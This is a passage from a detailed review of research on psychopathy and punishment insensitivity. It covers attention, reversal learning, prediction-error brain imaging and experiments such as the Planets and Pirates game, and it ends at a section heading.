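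Newman at first emphasised the pull of reward, but he later thought the main problem was attention. According to his theory of response modulation, a person with psychopathy who is pursuing a goal fails to take in information unrelated to it, even when that information would make most people stop and reconsider. A mugger concentrating on a wallet may barely register the victim's face. If asked what the victim was feeling, he could say, and he might even be affected by it.

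Unlike Blair's theory, this one predicts that people with psychopathy will react normally to a threat when they are attending to it, and that they will overlook irrelevant information even if it has no emotional content. It also explains the card game results, since a player intent on the next win does not stop to consider recent losses unless something makes him wait.

The attention account is sometimes compatible with the idea of a strong drive for reward. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) measured heart rate and response speed in psychopathic offenders during passive avoidance tasks. In their first study, the results for low-anxiety offenders best fitted both a strong drive for reward and poor response modulation, and gave less support to a weak reaction to punishment. Their second study did not clearly support any of the three explanations.

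### Fear that depends on the task

The most striking evidence for the theory comes from experiments on the startle reflex. In 2010 Newman and colleagues tested 125 prisoners assessed with the PCL-R. The prisoners saw coloured letters, and the colour indicated whether they might receive a shock. At unpredictable moments a loud noise triggered the startle reflex.

The researchers kept the threat the same but varied the prisoners' task. In one condition, prisoners reported the letter's colour, which forced them to attend to the signal for shock. In the others, they reported something unrelated to the shock, such as whether the letter was upper or lower case. When reporting the colour, prisoners with high psychopathy scores blinked harder under threat, as the others did. When they reported something else, the threat affected their blinks much less than it affected the other prisoners'.

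The result was essentially the same when the researchers used Factor 1 scores instead of total scores. Lykken's theory does not easily explain this result, because someone whose only deficit was low fear should have reacted weakly in every task. A high tolerance for pain cannot explain it either, since the prisoners faced the threat of the same shocks in every condition.

Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman (2011) then tried to locate the problem more exactly. In *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, they tested 87 new prisoners and varied both the task and whether the threat cue appeared early or late. Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay of attention and emotion*, repeated the procedure in a brain scanner with 24 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without. A trial in the scanner went as follows:

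1. A coloured box or a letter appears alone for a fifth of a second. A red box means that a shock may follow, and a green box means that it will not.
2. The other item joins it for another fifth of a second.
3. The screen goes blank for 1.2 seconds. On one in five of the trials with a red box, a shock comes at the end of this period.
4. A word such as "red" or "upper" appears, and the prisoner presses a button to indicate whether it matches the colour of the box or the case of the letter.

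Each prisoner knew in advance whether the question would be about the box or the letter. The experiments found a weakness in only one of the four combinations:

| Prisoner has to report | Appears first | Weaker startle response to threat in psychopathy (2011) | Weaker amygdala response to threat in psychopathy (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Letter | Yes | Yes |
| Letter | Box | Not overall | No |
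| Box colour | Box | No | No |
| Box colour | Letter | No | No |

Prisoners with psychopathy reacted less than others to a red box that appeared after they had begun to concentrate on the letter. When the box appeared a fifth of a second earlier, the difference disappeared, except that in the 2011 experiment prisoners with psychopathy who also had good working memory still seemed able to shut out the threat. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues concluded that an early bottleneck in attention makes it hard for people with psychopathy to take in other information once they have focused on something relevant to their goal.

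Larson and colleagues also found that the prisoners with psychopathy had more activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people concentrate on a task. Among these prisoners, those with more activity there had less in the amygdala (correlations in three areas ranged from −0.44 to −0.73), and the prefrontal activity statistically accounted for the weak amygdala response. This fits the idea that intense concentration blocks the threat, but a weak signal from the amygdala could also make it easier to keep concentrating. The researchers also chose both regions because the groups differed there, which makes a statistical link between them easier to find.

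The amygdala results cannot establish that prisoners with psychopathy respond normally to the threat of a shock, because the measure did not detect a response to that threat in prisoners without psychopathy. Neither group showed significantly more amygdala activity for red boxes than for green ones in any condition. In the one condition where the groups differed, the amygdala of the prisoners without psychopathy responded almost identically to both colours. When these prisoners reported the colour of a box that appeared first, their amygdala activity was significantly lower for red.

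Larson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not expect this. They point out that a meta-analysis of similar experiments found no consistent amygdala activity in healthy people either, and that demanding tasks tend to dampen the amygdala's response. They also note that the startle experiment with the same procedure produced nearly the same pattern of group differences. This is their best argument, but it means the case rests mainly on the startle experiments, and the scans add rather little to it.

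In a related experiment, White and colleagues (2012) showed fearful faces to young people with callous-unemotional traits while they judged whether two lines beside the face were parallel. When the judgment was easy, their amygdala responded less to the faces than that of other young people. When it was hard, the groups did not differ. White and colleagues took this as evidence against a bottleneck, since a harder task should have made the deficit more obvious. Larson and colleagues reply that a hard enough task prevents anyone from taking in the faces, so the groups would respond alike. That is plausible, but it means the theory can explain both a difference between the groups and the lack of one.

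The University of Wisconsin–Madison laboratory that did the startle work states on its website, in *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, that it has "convincingly demonstrated" that reduced fear in psychopathy results from a problem with early attention. This claim is too strong, because Newman was an author of all three adult experiments and the theory needs similar results from researchers who have no stake in it. The startle results are still impressive, because the same group reacted normally or weakly to the same threat depending on the task. The laboratory also reports preliminary evidence that training in attention can reduce the fear deficit. Training studies would test the theory better than another comparison of groups, because they would show whether changing attention changes the reaction.

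### The meta-analysis and the reply

*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples with 7,340 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.20 with poor response modulation, equivalent to a difference between groups of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with psychopathy would do worse than a randomly chosen person without it about 61% of the time.

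The correlation accounts for only 4% of the variation between people, and it may be an overestimate. Smith and Lilienfeld tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones, and found signs of it with both methods they used. The results also varied a good deal with the task, the measure of psychopathy and the participants' anxiety.

Two of the findings favour Newman's theory. The deficit appeared in tasks with and without emotional content, which his theory predicts and a theory based only on fear does not. It also extended to both dimensions of psychopathy, so it is not merely a feature of impulsive people. The size of the deficit does not favour an attention explanation over a threat explanation, though. The meta-analysis by Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil, described earlier, found a correlation of 0.21 for weak automatic reactions to threat.

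Smith and Lilienfeld concluded that the theory, at least in its current form, is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole, because it conflicts with several findings that other researchers have replicated. Newman's group replied that the review had confused the theory with the tasks used to test it, misunderstood how it had changed, and misread its predictions about passive avoidance. They also accused Smith and Lilienfeld of bias towards the low-fear theory.

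The complaint about the tasks has some merit. An experiment from the 1980s that pits winning money against losing it may provide little evidence about what happens in the first fifth of a second after a letter appears, and averaging the two kinds of experiment could hide a strong effect in one of them. But the changes to the theory are also part of the difficulty, because a theory that began with the pull of reward and ended with an early bottleneck in attention can accommodate many results that its original version did not predict.

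Some of the experiments on fear are particularly hard for the attention account to explain. Hare's countdown task and Veit's conditioning experiment both found weak sweating before a shock, although participants had little to do except watch and wait, so it is not obvious what goal could have distracted them. Newman's group can cite the robust fear conditioning that Schultz and colleagues found in prisoners with primary psychopathy, who had to keep reporting how strongly they expected a shock. People with psychopathy may be less engaged by a threat they only have to watch than by one they have to report on. If so, Newman's group would need to claim that they neglect a threat whenever no task requires them to use it, and not only when another goal has captured their attention.

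Blair's account and Newman's could both be partly right. A child who has just grabbed a toy is probably concentrating on it, so he may miss the other child's crying, which in Blair's account would teach him not to grab.

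## Reversal learning and prediction errors in the brain

In most passive avoidance tasks, a stimulus that leads to losses does so throughout the task. Outside the laboratory, an action that used to be rewarded can start to be punished, and a person who learned the old rule has to notice the change and adjust. Reversal learning tasks test this ability. Researchers have also used them, along with passive avoidance tasks, to look for abnormal prediction errors in the brains of antisocial people.

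### When the odds swap

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between a picture of a chair and a picture of a lamp. Choosing the chair wins 100 points on 80% of trials and loses 100 points on the rest. Choosing the lamp wins on only 20% of trials. After 25 trials, the odds swap without warning.

A loss on the chair is four times as likely after the swap as before it, so several losses in a row are strong evidence of a swap. If the player starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the odds have already swapped, the laws of probability give:

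| Losses in a row on the chair | Chance that the odds have swapped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 77% |

A sensible player would put up with one loss and switch after two or three.

Someone who does not understand the game, or does not care about points, will do badly even in the trials before the swap. If a participant instead learns to choose the chair and then keeps choosing it long after the swap, they seem to have trouble updating what they have learned.

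Healthy people update quickly, at least when the feedback is reliable. In *Common Neural Mechanisms Underlying Reversal Learning by Reward and Punishment*, Xue, Xue and colleagues (2013) taught 47 healthy men which of two keys to press for each abstract pattern in a series, then swapped the correct keys. On the first trial after the swap, the men mostly gave the old answer and were right only about 24% of the time. On the second trial, they were right 57% of the time when earning points and 53% when avoiding mild shocks.

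Xue and colleagues also found that different brain regions responded at two stages of reversal learning. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, responded when the men first learned from an error that the rule had changed. The right lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring insula responded later, when the men gave the new answer despite having practised the old one. A person could therefore do badly at reversal learning by missing the change or by failing to override a habit.

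Slow learning is a third possibility. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the chair is worth 0.6 on average before the swap and −0.6 after it. A player who follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule and picks whichever picture he values more will usually settle on the chair within a few trials, whatever his learning rate. After the swap, his value for the chair falls from 0.6 to below zero in about two more choices if his learning rate is 0.3, but in about seven if it is 0.1. Good first learning followed by poor reversal is therefore weaker evidence of a special problem with updating than it seems.

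### Do people with psychopathy fail to reverse?

In 2006 Salima Budhani, Rebecca Richell and James Blair reported that adults with psychopathy learned the original choices as well as the comparison group but did worse after the odds were swapped. Blair's integrated emotion systems model predicts this trouble with reversal.

The review *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* notes that researchers have also linked psychopathy to switching more often after a win. A player who did not mind losing would stay with the chair too long, but would have no reason to abandon the lamp just after it had won. This switching looks more like a weak grasp of which picture is currently better.

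Instructions also affect whether offenders with psychopathy show a reversal deficit. Brazil, Maes and colleagues (2013), in *Reversal deficits in individuals with psychopathy in explicit but not implicit learning*, compared offenders with psychopathy and healthy people on a reaction-time task in which cues helped to predict what came next. In the first experiment, nobody told the participants that there was anything to learn. In the second, the researchers asked them to look for predictive relationships and learn them. The groups learned the original relationships about equally well in both experiments. When the relationships reversed, the offenders did worse than the healthy group only in the second experiment.

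This is hard to reconcile with Newman's response modulation theory, which implies that people with psychopathy should do best when learning is their goal. It is also evidence against a general inability to update, since the offenders adjusted normally when learning was incidental. Brazil and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in using information deliberately rather than automatically. That is nearly the opposite of the findings on empathy and perspective-taking described earlier, in which offenders did better when they tried. However, Brazil and colleagues drew their comparison group from outside the criminal justice system and relied on participants' own reports of drug use.

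Both limitations matter because offenders differ from other people in many ways besides psychopathy. In 2017 Monika Dargis and colleagues studied reversal learning in criminal offenders with two of these differences in mind, substance use and childhood maltreatment. Both are common among people with psychopathy, and either might impair reversal on its own. *Fronto-temporal white matter connectivity predicts reversal learning errors* (Alm, Rolheiser and colleagues, 2015) lists some kinds of substance abuse, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and bipolar disorder among the conditions in which researchers have found poor reversal. If prisoners with psychopathy do worse at reversal than healthy volunteers, the cause may therefore be something other than psychopathy, such as years of heavy drinking.

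Even a reliable reversal deficit would be weak evidence about the amygdala. Early experimenters found that animals with amygdala damage reversed poorly, but Alm and colleagues cite several later studies in which such damage left reversal intact or improved it. Monkeys reversed normally after an injected toxin destroyed only the cells of the orbitofrontal cortex, but poorly after surgeons removed the tissue by suction, which also damaged the white matter beneath. The connections between the temporal and frontal lobes may matter more than either region alone. In the 33 healthy young adults whom Alm and colleagues scanned, a property of the main left-hemisphere tract joining these lobes predicted errors after a reversal but not performance before it.

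### Brain responses to punished errors

In 2008, Finger, Marsh and colleagues published the first brain-scanning study of reversal learning in children with psychopathic traits. They tested 42 young people aged 10 to 17. Fourteen had psychopathic traits and either conduct disorder or the milder oppositional defiant disorder, 14 had only ADHD, and 14 were healthy. The ADHD group was useful because many children with psychopathic traits also have ADHD.

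The researchers focused on punished reversal errors, the trials on which a child chose the formerly better picture after the swap and lost points. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex normally becomes less active on these trials. The children with psychopathic traits did not show the usual decrease, so the region was more active in them than in the healthy children. The children with ADHD alone did not show this abnormality.

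Brain regions that help people change their response straight after a loss worked normally in the children with psychopathic traits, and these children did not perform worse in the scanner. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the children could change course immediately but were slow to lower the long-term value they gave the old choice, which would make them likely to return to it.

Gregory, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *Punishment and psychopathy*, used the same task with 50 men in England. Twelve were violent offenders with both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 were violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder alone, and 18 had no convictions. The offenders' crimes included murder, rape and grievous bodily harm. The researchers used the European PCL-R cut-off of 25, and no one in the psychopathy group scored above 30.

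The men chose between line drawings of animals or furniture and won or lost 100 points. Some pairs gave accurate feedback every time, and others gave it 80% of the time. The three groups made similar numbers of errors before and after the reversal. This is weak evidence that psychopathy leaves reversal learning intact, because the psychopathy group was small and the researchers had made the scanner version easier so that the groups would perform alike. They did this because a group that makes more errors will have different brain activity for that reason alone.

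The brain responses did differ. In the men without psychopathy, both offenders and non-offenders, the posterior cingulate cortex was less active after punished reversal errors than after rewarded correct choices. In the men with psychopathy, it was more active after the punished errors. This region, towards the back of the brain's midline, helps to track value and adapt behaviour when circumstances change. The right anterior insula also responded more in the men with psychopathy than in the other offenders, although the difference from the non-offenders appeared only at a more lenient statistical threshold.

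Gregory and colleagues had predicted stronger activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the caudate (part of the upper striatum) and the posterior cingulate. They found it only in the posterior cingulate, so the study did not replicate the abnormality that Finger and colleagues had found in children. Still, across all the offenders, those with higher PCL-R scores tended to have more posterior cingulate activity after punished errors, whereas the number of symptoms of antisocial personality disorder was unrelated to this activity. This suggests that the finding is related to psychopathy and not only to a history of bad conduct.

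### Fitting a learning model to a brain scan

Comparing punished errors with rewarded choices cannot isolate a prediction error, as Gregory and colleagues acknowledge. A punished error differs from a rewarded choice in the outcome, in how surprising that outcome was, and in the value the player had given to the picture. To separate these, researchers combine scanning with a learning model:

1. They choose a rule for learning, usually a version of Rescorla-Wagner, and a rule that turns expected values into probabilities of choosing.
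2. They set the learning rate so that the model's predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible.
3. They run the model through the choices and outcomes in the order they occurred. This gives an expected value and a prediction error for every trial.
4. They test whether activity in a brain region rises and falls with those numbers, using the expected value at the moment of choice and the prediction error when the outcome appears.
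5. They compare the strength and direction of that relationship between groups.

For instance, if a player values the chair at 0.6, a win gives a prediction error of +0.4 and a loss gives −1.6. In healthy people, activity in the striatum tends to rise with positive errors and fall with negative ones. A region that reacts the same way to every loss, however surprising, is not tracking the prediction error.

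The first two steps don't require brain scans. For example, *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* used a computational model of avoidance to find abnormal updating in ordinary volunteers with high psychopathic traits.

In 2013 Stuart White and colleagues applied the full procedure to 38 young people aged 10 to 18 during a passive avoidance task. Twenty had a disruptive behaviour disorder, meaning conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, and 18 were healthy. The results went in different directions:

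| What the model calculated | Region | Result in disruptive youths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, when choosing to respond | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Weaker tracking |
| Expected value, when holding back | Anterior insula and caudate | Weaker tracking |
| Prediction error after a reward | Caudate | Weaker tracking |
| Prediction error after a punishment | Caudate | Activity rose with worse-than-expected outcomes, where it normally falls |

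The disruptive youths' choices also followed expected value less closely. Fewer disruptive than healthy youths showed a significant link between the value the model calculated for a stimulus and whether they responded to it. This could plausibly lead to bad decisions, because someone with only a vague sense of what an action is worth will not reliably avoid harmful ones.

Poor model fit would also affect the scan results. If the model describes the disruptive youths' learning less accurately, it also estimates their expectations less accurately, which makes any relationship with brain activity look weaker than it is. Poor fit could therefore explain much of the weak tracking. But random inaccuracy would not reverse a relationship, so the punishment result is harder to explain this way.

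White's team expected the abnormalities to be worse in youths with more callous-unemotional traits but found no such relationship, though they could easily have missed one with a sample of 20. *Disrupted expected value signaling in youth with disruptive behavior disorders* (White, Fowler and colleagues, 2014) reported weak tracking of expected value in the caudate, thalamus and posterior cingulate when the outcomes were something other than money. This was also unrelated to callousness. Maltreated children show weak expected-value signals too, so the problem may be common to several groups of troubled children.

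### A missing signal and a reversed one

In Blair's original account, aversive learning could go wrong because too little information reached the amygdala, the amygdala responded too weakly, or connections were strengthened too little. All three imply that punishment should have a weaker effect on the brain than usual. Whether the finding of more activity after punishment contradicts this depends on what the region normally does.

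In an invented example, a brain region's activity changes by half of the prediction error in healthy people. The table compares it with a region that ignores prediction errors and one that responds to them in the opposite direction. The surprising loss comes from a picture worth 0.6, and the expected loss from one worth −0.6:

| Response to prediction errors | Surprising loss (error −1.6) | Expected loss (error −0.4) |
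|---|---|---|
| Typical | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Activity in a brain region that signals punishment normally falls after a surprising loss. If the signal is missing, activity does not fall, so the region is more active than in healthy people. A report of "increased activity" is therefore compatible with a complete absence of the punishment signal. The result from Finger and colleagues can be read this way, since the main abnormality was that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not fall.

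The results of the other two studies are harder to explain by a missing signal. In White's disruptive youths, the caudate became more active as outcomes fell further below expectation, whereas a region with no signal would respond equally to surprising and expected losses. In the men Gregory and colleagues scanned, the posterior cingulate responded more to punished errors than to rewarded choices. If the signal were missing, it would have responded about equally to both. Those men also changed their choices about as well as everyone else, so information about their losses must have reached the parts of the brain that control choice.

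Gregory and colleagues concluded that men with psychopathy process punishment in a "highly atypical way", rather than simply being insensitive to it. That is reasonable for this task, but it does not explain what the extra activity does. The men may have found the loss more surprising, or worked harder to correct their mistake, so more activity in a region that usually responds to reward does not mean that they enjoyed losing. The anterior insula responds to errors and to anything else that seems important, so a strong response there could even mean that the men paid more attention to the loss than usual.

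A larger penalty or a treatment that amplifies the signal might help if the signal is merely weak, but if it runs in the wrong direction, amplifying it could make learning worse. White's team warned against treatments that only boost the responsiveness of these regions.

### The study of 178 adolescents

Zhang, Aloi and colleagues (2023), in *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, tested a much larger sample of 101 adolescents with conduct disorder and 77 typically developing adolescents, aged 14 to 18. Participants saw four shapes, one at a time, 27 times each. Responding to two of the shapes won $1 or $5 in virtual money 80% of the time, and responding to the other two lost the same amounts 80% of the time. The adolescents with conduct disorder chose correctly on 69% of trials, compared with 78% for the typically developing group.

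In both groups, the striatum responded more to winning than to losing, but the difference was smaller in the adolescents with conduct disorder. Among these adolescents, those with more callous-unemotional traits showed a smaller difference in part of the striatum and in several frontal regions. Irritability, which is also common in conduct disorder, was unrelated to the difference. Callous-unemotional traits did not predict how well the adolescents played, so the study does not link these traits to worse learning.

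A smaller gap could come from a weak response to winning, an unusually strong response to losing, or both. It is compatible with White's finding that reward signals in the caudate were weak and punishment signals went in the wrong direction, but does not confirm it. Zhang and colleagues did not test prediction errors because their version of the task had not produced a strong enough signal in pilot work. ADHD could also explain the difference between the groups, since 80% of the adolescents with conduct disorder had it. It is less likely to explain the link with callousness, which remained when the researchers controlled for its severity.

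Zhang and colleagues argue that their results count against both an unusually strong drive for reward and Newman's idea that attention to reward crowds out attention to punishment. But *Reward Processing in Children With Disruptive Behavior Disorders and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, the large American study described earlier, found stronger brain responses to reward in callous children with behavioural disorders. Those children were about five years younger and knew in advance what every signal meant, whereas Zhang's adolescents had to work it out. The location also differs. Dugré and Potvin point out that the link with callousness in Zhang's study was in the upper striatum, not the lower part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, where Buckholtz had measured dopamine. A child might respond strongly to rewards and still be poor at learning from them.

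Blair co-authored the studies led by Finger, White, Gregory and Zhang. He deserves credit for publishing results that complicate his own theory, but other laboratories need to replicate the findings, particularly in adults. According to the review that discussed switching after wins, researchers studying the brain basis of reinforcement learning had so far fitted computational learning models of this kind only in adolescents.

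The punishments were also mild. The men in Gregory's study lost points, and the adolescents in Zhang's lost money they did not really have. Xue and colleagues caution that such losses may not drive learning the way a shock does. An experiment with painful outcomes, covered in PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, found weaker brain responses in people with stronger affective traits, which is closer to what the simple theory predicts.

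## Three reasons punishment can fail to change behaviour

A man who gets a headache whenever he drinks red wine may keep drinking it for any of three reasons. The headaches may hardly bother him, he may like wine enough to accept them, or he may blame them on poor sleep. Someone who only watched him drink could not tell which reason applied.

*Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes three possible causes of punishment insensitivity. The punishment may not feel bad enough, the reward may outweigh it, or the individual may not learn which action leads to the punishment. More than one cause can operate at once.

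Theories of psychopathy emphasise different reasons. Lykken's low-fear theory is a version of the first. Behaviour that results from the second is usually called reward-dominant responding. Blair's integrated emotion systems model allows for the first and for slow learning, which is a form of the third. Newman's response modulation theory fits the third best, because a person who doesn't notice a punishment cannot connect it with what they did.

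### Why weak feeling and slow learning look alike

The table uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to calculate V, the expected punishment, for a typical learner, for someone on whom punishment makes a third of the usual impression, and for someone who learns at a third of the usual speed:

| Punishments so far | Typical (α = 0.3, λ = 1) | Low valuation (α = 0.3, λ = 1/3) | Slow learning (α = 0.1, λ = 1) |
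|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Eventual limit | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The two poor learners are identical after one punishment and only 0.05 apart after three. Later, the learner with low valuation levels off at 0.33, while the slow learner keeps climbing towards 1.

The boy who grabbed toys in an earlier example would eventually stop if his only problem were slow learning, but he would keep grabbing them if the girl's crying bothered him too little or he wanted the toys enough.

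A larger penalty does not at first distinguish the two poor learners. Tripling it raises λ to 1 for the learner with low valuation and to 3 for the slow learner, but V reaches 0.30 for both after one punishment.

A low learning rate is also only the simplest form of the third cause. The wine drinker may learn quickly that headaches follow bad nights, and further headaches will only strengthen his mistake. To tell the causes apart, experimenters need to measure more than how often someone repeats the punished action:

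| Cause | Dislike of the punishment | Reaction to a warning of it | Pull of reward | Knowledge of which action brings it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment does not feel bad | Weak | Weak | Normal | Normal |
| Reward outweighs punishment | Normal | Normal | Strong | Normal |
| Action not linked to punishment | Normal | Normal | Normal | Poor |

### Rats that feared the shock and kept pressing

The 2019 experiment examined several of these things at once in 48 rats. The rats first learned to press two levers for food. The researchers then changed one lever so that pressing it could also bring a warning cue followed by a shock. Throughout, they measured the rate of lever pressing. A rat that had learned which lever was dangerous would press it less than the other, and a rat that feared the cue would press less while the cue was on.

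Fifteen rats learned to avoid the dangerous lever, and 33 largely did not. Before the shocks began, the two groups had pressed equally often for food, so the second group was not unusually keen on food. Both groups also reacted about equally to the warning cue, which suggests that the shocks frightened them both. If a general insensitivity to unpleasant things had caused the difference, the rats that avoided the lever least should also have feared the cue least. But in the only significant correlation, on the first day, rats that feared the cue more tended to avoid the lever less.

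The insensitive rats pressed both levers somewhat less than before, as one might expect if they had learned that the place was dangerous but not what made it dangerous. The evidence that the rats fall into two types is weaker than the evidence that they differed in learning. Dividing them into two, three or four clusters fitted the data about equally well, and with three clusters, one consisted of four females that were unusually sensitive to both the cue and the lever by the end.

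### Planets and Pirates

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, turned the procedure into an online game. They recruited 245 Australian psychology students and analysed the 135 who passed checks on their attention. The game, called Planets and Pirates, goes as follows:

1. Two planets stay on the screen. For two blocks of three minutes, the player clicks on either planet to trade with it, and each trade has a 50% chance of earning 100 points.
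2. Pirates then arrive for three more blocks. Trading pays as before, but each click on one of the planets now has a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship. After six seconds on the screen, the pirates steal a fifth of the player's points.
3. Clicks on the other planet attract a different ship equally often, but it passes by harmlessly.
4. On half of the occasions when a ship appears, the player can pay 50 points for a shield that blocks any attack.
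5. After each block, the player rates how good or bad the planets, ships and outcomes seem, and estimates how often each planet and ship leads to an attack.

Players are not told which planet attracts the pirates. A click on either planet earns 50 points on average, but a click on the pirate planet also carries a one-in-five chance of losing a fifth of the player's total, an average loss of 4%. Without the shield, clicking on the pirate planet therefore loses more than it earns, on average, once the player has more than 1,250 points.

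By the last block, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet. The other 92 still divided their clicks about equally between the planets, and on average they gained almost nothing after the pirates arrived. The two groups clicked equally often overall, so the 92 were trying just as hard.

The insensitive players also disliked the attacks as much as the sensitive players did, which counts against the first cause. They rated rewards slightly lower, whereas the second cause predicts higher ratings. Both groups knew which ship attacked, and both clicked less while it was on the screen, but the insensitive players were much worse at saying which planet attracted it.

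The insensitive players reasoned sensibly from a wrong belief about what their clicks did. Suppose a player thinks that 30% of clicks on the blue planet attract the pirate ship and that 90% of pirate ships attack. If the other ship never attacks, the player should expect an attack after 27% of clicks on blue. In both groups, players' estimates of the danger were close to the results of this kind of calculation.

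Using only players' beliefs about which planet led to attacks, 85% of players could be correctly classified as sensitive or insensitive to punishment. Classifying everyone as insensitive would have been correct for only 68%. Questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and behavioural inhibition did not distinguish the groups.

Ignorance about the planets cannot explain how insensitive players used the shield. Sensitive players used it more against the pirate ship than against the harmless one. Insensitive players used it about as often overall but did not clearly use it more against the pirate ship, even though they knew which ship attacked. Some of them may also have had trouble acting on what they knew.

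### Telling people what they are doing wrong

The 2021 experiment could not show that wrong beliefs caused the bad choices. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, tested this by correcting the beliefs. After three blocks with pirates, they told players which planet had been attracting the pirates, made the players pass a quiz on it, and let them play one more block.

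Across three experiments with 404 students, the players fell into three groups. "Sensitive" players avoided the pirate planet before anyone explained it, "unaware" players began to avoid it after the explanation, and "compulsive" players largely continued as before. The researchers used "compulsive" only to describe the behaviour, without assuming a cause.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
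|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delay between click and ship | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| 2 | Chance that a click attracts a ship | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | Rare heavy losses or frequent light ones | 33 | 39 | 22 |

Of the 300 players who had not learned from experience, 191 changed their behaviour after the explanation. The explanation did not make losing points more unpleasant or winning them less attractive, so the change is strong evidence for the third cause in these players. The explanation may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted them to do, but the players already wanted points, and the unaware group went on to earn as many points as the sensitive group.

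On average, the compulsive players kept attributing too many attacks to the safe planet even after passing the quiz. Many of them, however, corrected their beliefs and came to like the pirate planet less, but still kept clicking on it. None of the three causes describes these players well, because they disliked losing points, did not value rewards unusually highly and knew which action was responsible.

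Delaying the ship by up to three seconds made no clear difference, but how often it appeared did. In the third experiment, some players had a 10% chance per click of losing 40% of their points, and others had a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss per click was 4% in both groups, but players avoided the frequent, small losses better. Players who faced rare losses were also more likely to ignore the explanation. This suggests that prison may be a weak deterrent to theft, because it is severe but follows only a small share of thefts. However, losing points in a game for a few minutes is a poor model of a criminal career.

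The researchers did not select these players for psychopathy or measure it in their questionnaires. According to the team's account, *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?*, the players were mostly women aged 18 or 19, whereas most research on psychopathy concerns male prisoners. Psychopathy is also rare, whereas about two thirds of the students in the 2021 experiment were insensitive to punishment in this game.

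Later work suggests that the three types are real. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* reports that they were stable over time in a more diverse sample and predicted people's later decisions. In *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task*, Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues (2026) independently replicated the types but found no association with psychological disorders or personality traits.

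Blaming the wrong action does not seem to explain some earlier findings on psychopathy. Blair's passive avoidance game showed each number alone, so participants were unlikely to confuse which response had lost points, yet those with psychopathy made more errors. In Veit's fear-conditioning experiment, the offenders knew which face predicted the shock but did not sweat more when they saw it. The punishment-insensitive students, by contrast, recognised the pirate ship and reacted to it.

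Newman's card game fits the third cause better, because forcing players to pause and showing them their past results helped them without making losses more unpleasant. The explanation about the planets helped in the same way.

### Learning that an action is safe

Takeyuki Oba and colleagues tested whether students with psychopathic traits differed in learning rate and in the impact of outcomes. For the first experiment in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, they screened 411 students and analysed 21 who scored high on callous and manipulative traits and 22 who scored low. They avoided recruiting very anxious students because earlier researchers had often found learning problems only in people with psychopathy who were not anxious.

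The students saw four abstract images, 60 times each. They could win 10 yen with two of the images and lose 10 yen with the other two. In each pair, the right response was to press a key for one image and hold back for the other. The right response led to the better result 80% of the time.

Oba's model updates the value of an action by a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

V becomes V + α(ρr − V).

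Here r is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for neither, and ρ is how strongly outcomes affect a particular person, so ρr takes the place of λ. The best-fitting version gave each student four learning rates. Images that could lead to a win had one rate for results that were better than expected and another for results that were worse, and images that could lead to a loss had their own two rates.

The high and low scorers made similar numbers of errors, and ρ did not differ between them. Their learning rates after an actual loss did not differ either, averaging 0.16 and 0.15. Their learning rates did differ after they avoided a loss, averaging 0.33 in the high scorers and 0.49 in the low scorers.

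For example, suppose unlucky losses have lowered the value of holding back to −0.6, although holding back is the right response. The student holds back again and loses nothing. The prediction error is +0.6, so the value recovers to about −0.30 in a typical low scorer but only to −0.40 in a typical high scorer. A high scorer therefore needs more good experiences to learn that holding back is safe.

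This supports slow learning, one form of the third cause, over low valuation. But the high scorers were slow to learn about safety, and they learned from losses as fast as anyone else. Their slowness also had no visible effect on how well they played, so it does little to explain why someone would keep doing what gets them punished. The best-fitting model used a single ρ for both wins and losses, so it could not show whether losses in particular had less impact.

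The finding replicated only in part. In a second experiment with 55 students, callous and manipulative traits were almost unrelated to the learning rate after an avoided loss (r = −0.06). A negative relationship appeared only in students who scored low on impulsive traits, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047) in an analysis that tested many combinations of traits and parameters. Students who scored higher on callous and manipulative traits also learned faster from wins, which had not happened in the first experiment. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*, a later study by Oba, reports a partly consistent result in people with high psychopathic traits and low anxiety, but describes it as preliminary.

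### Knowing about danger without holding back

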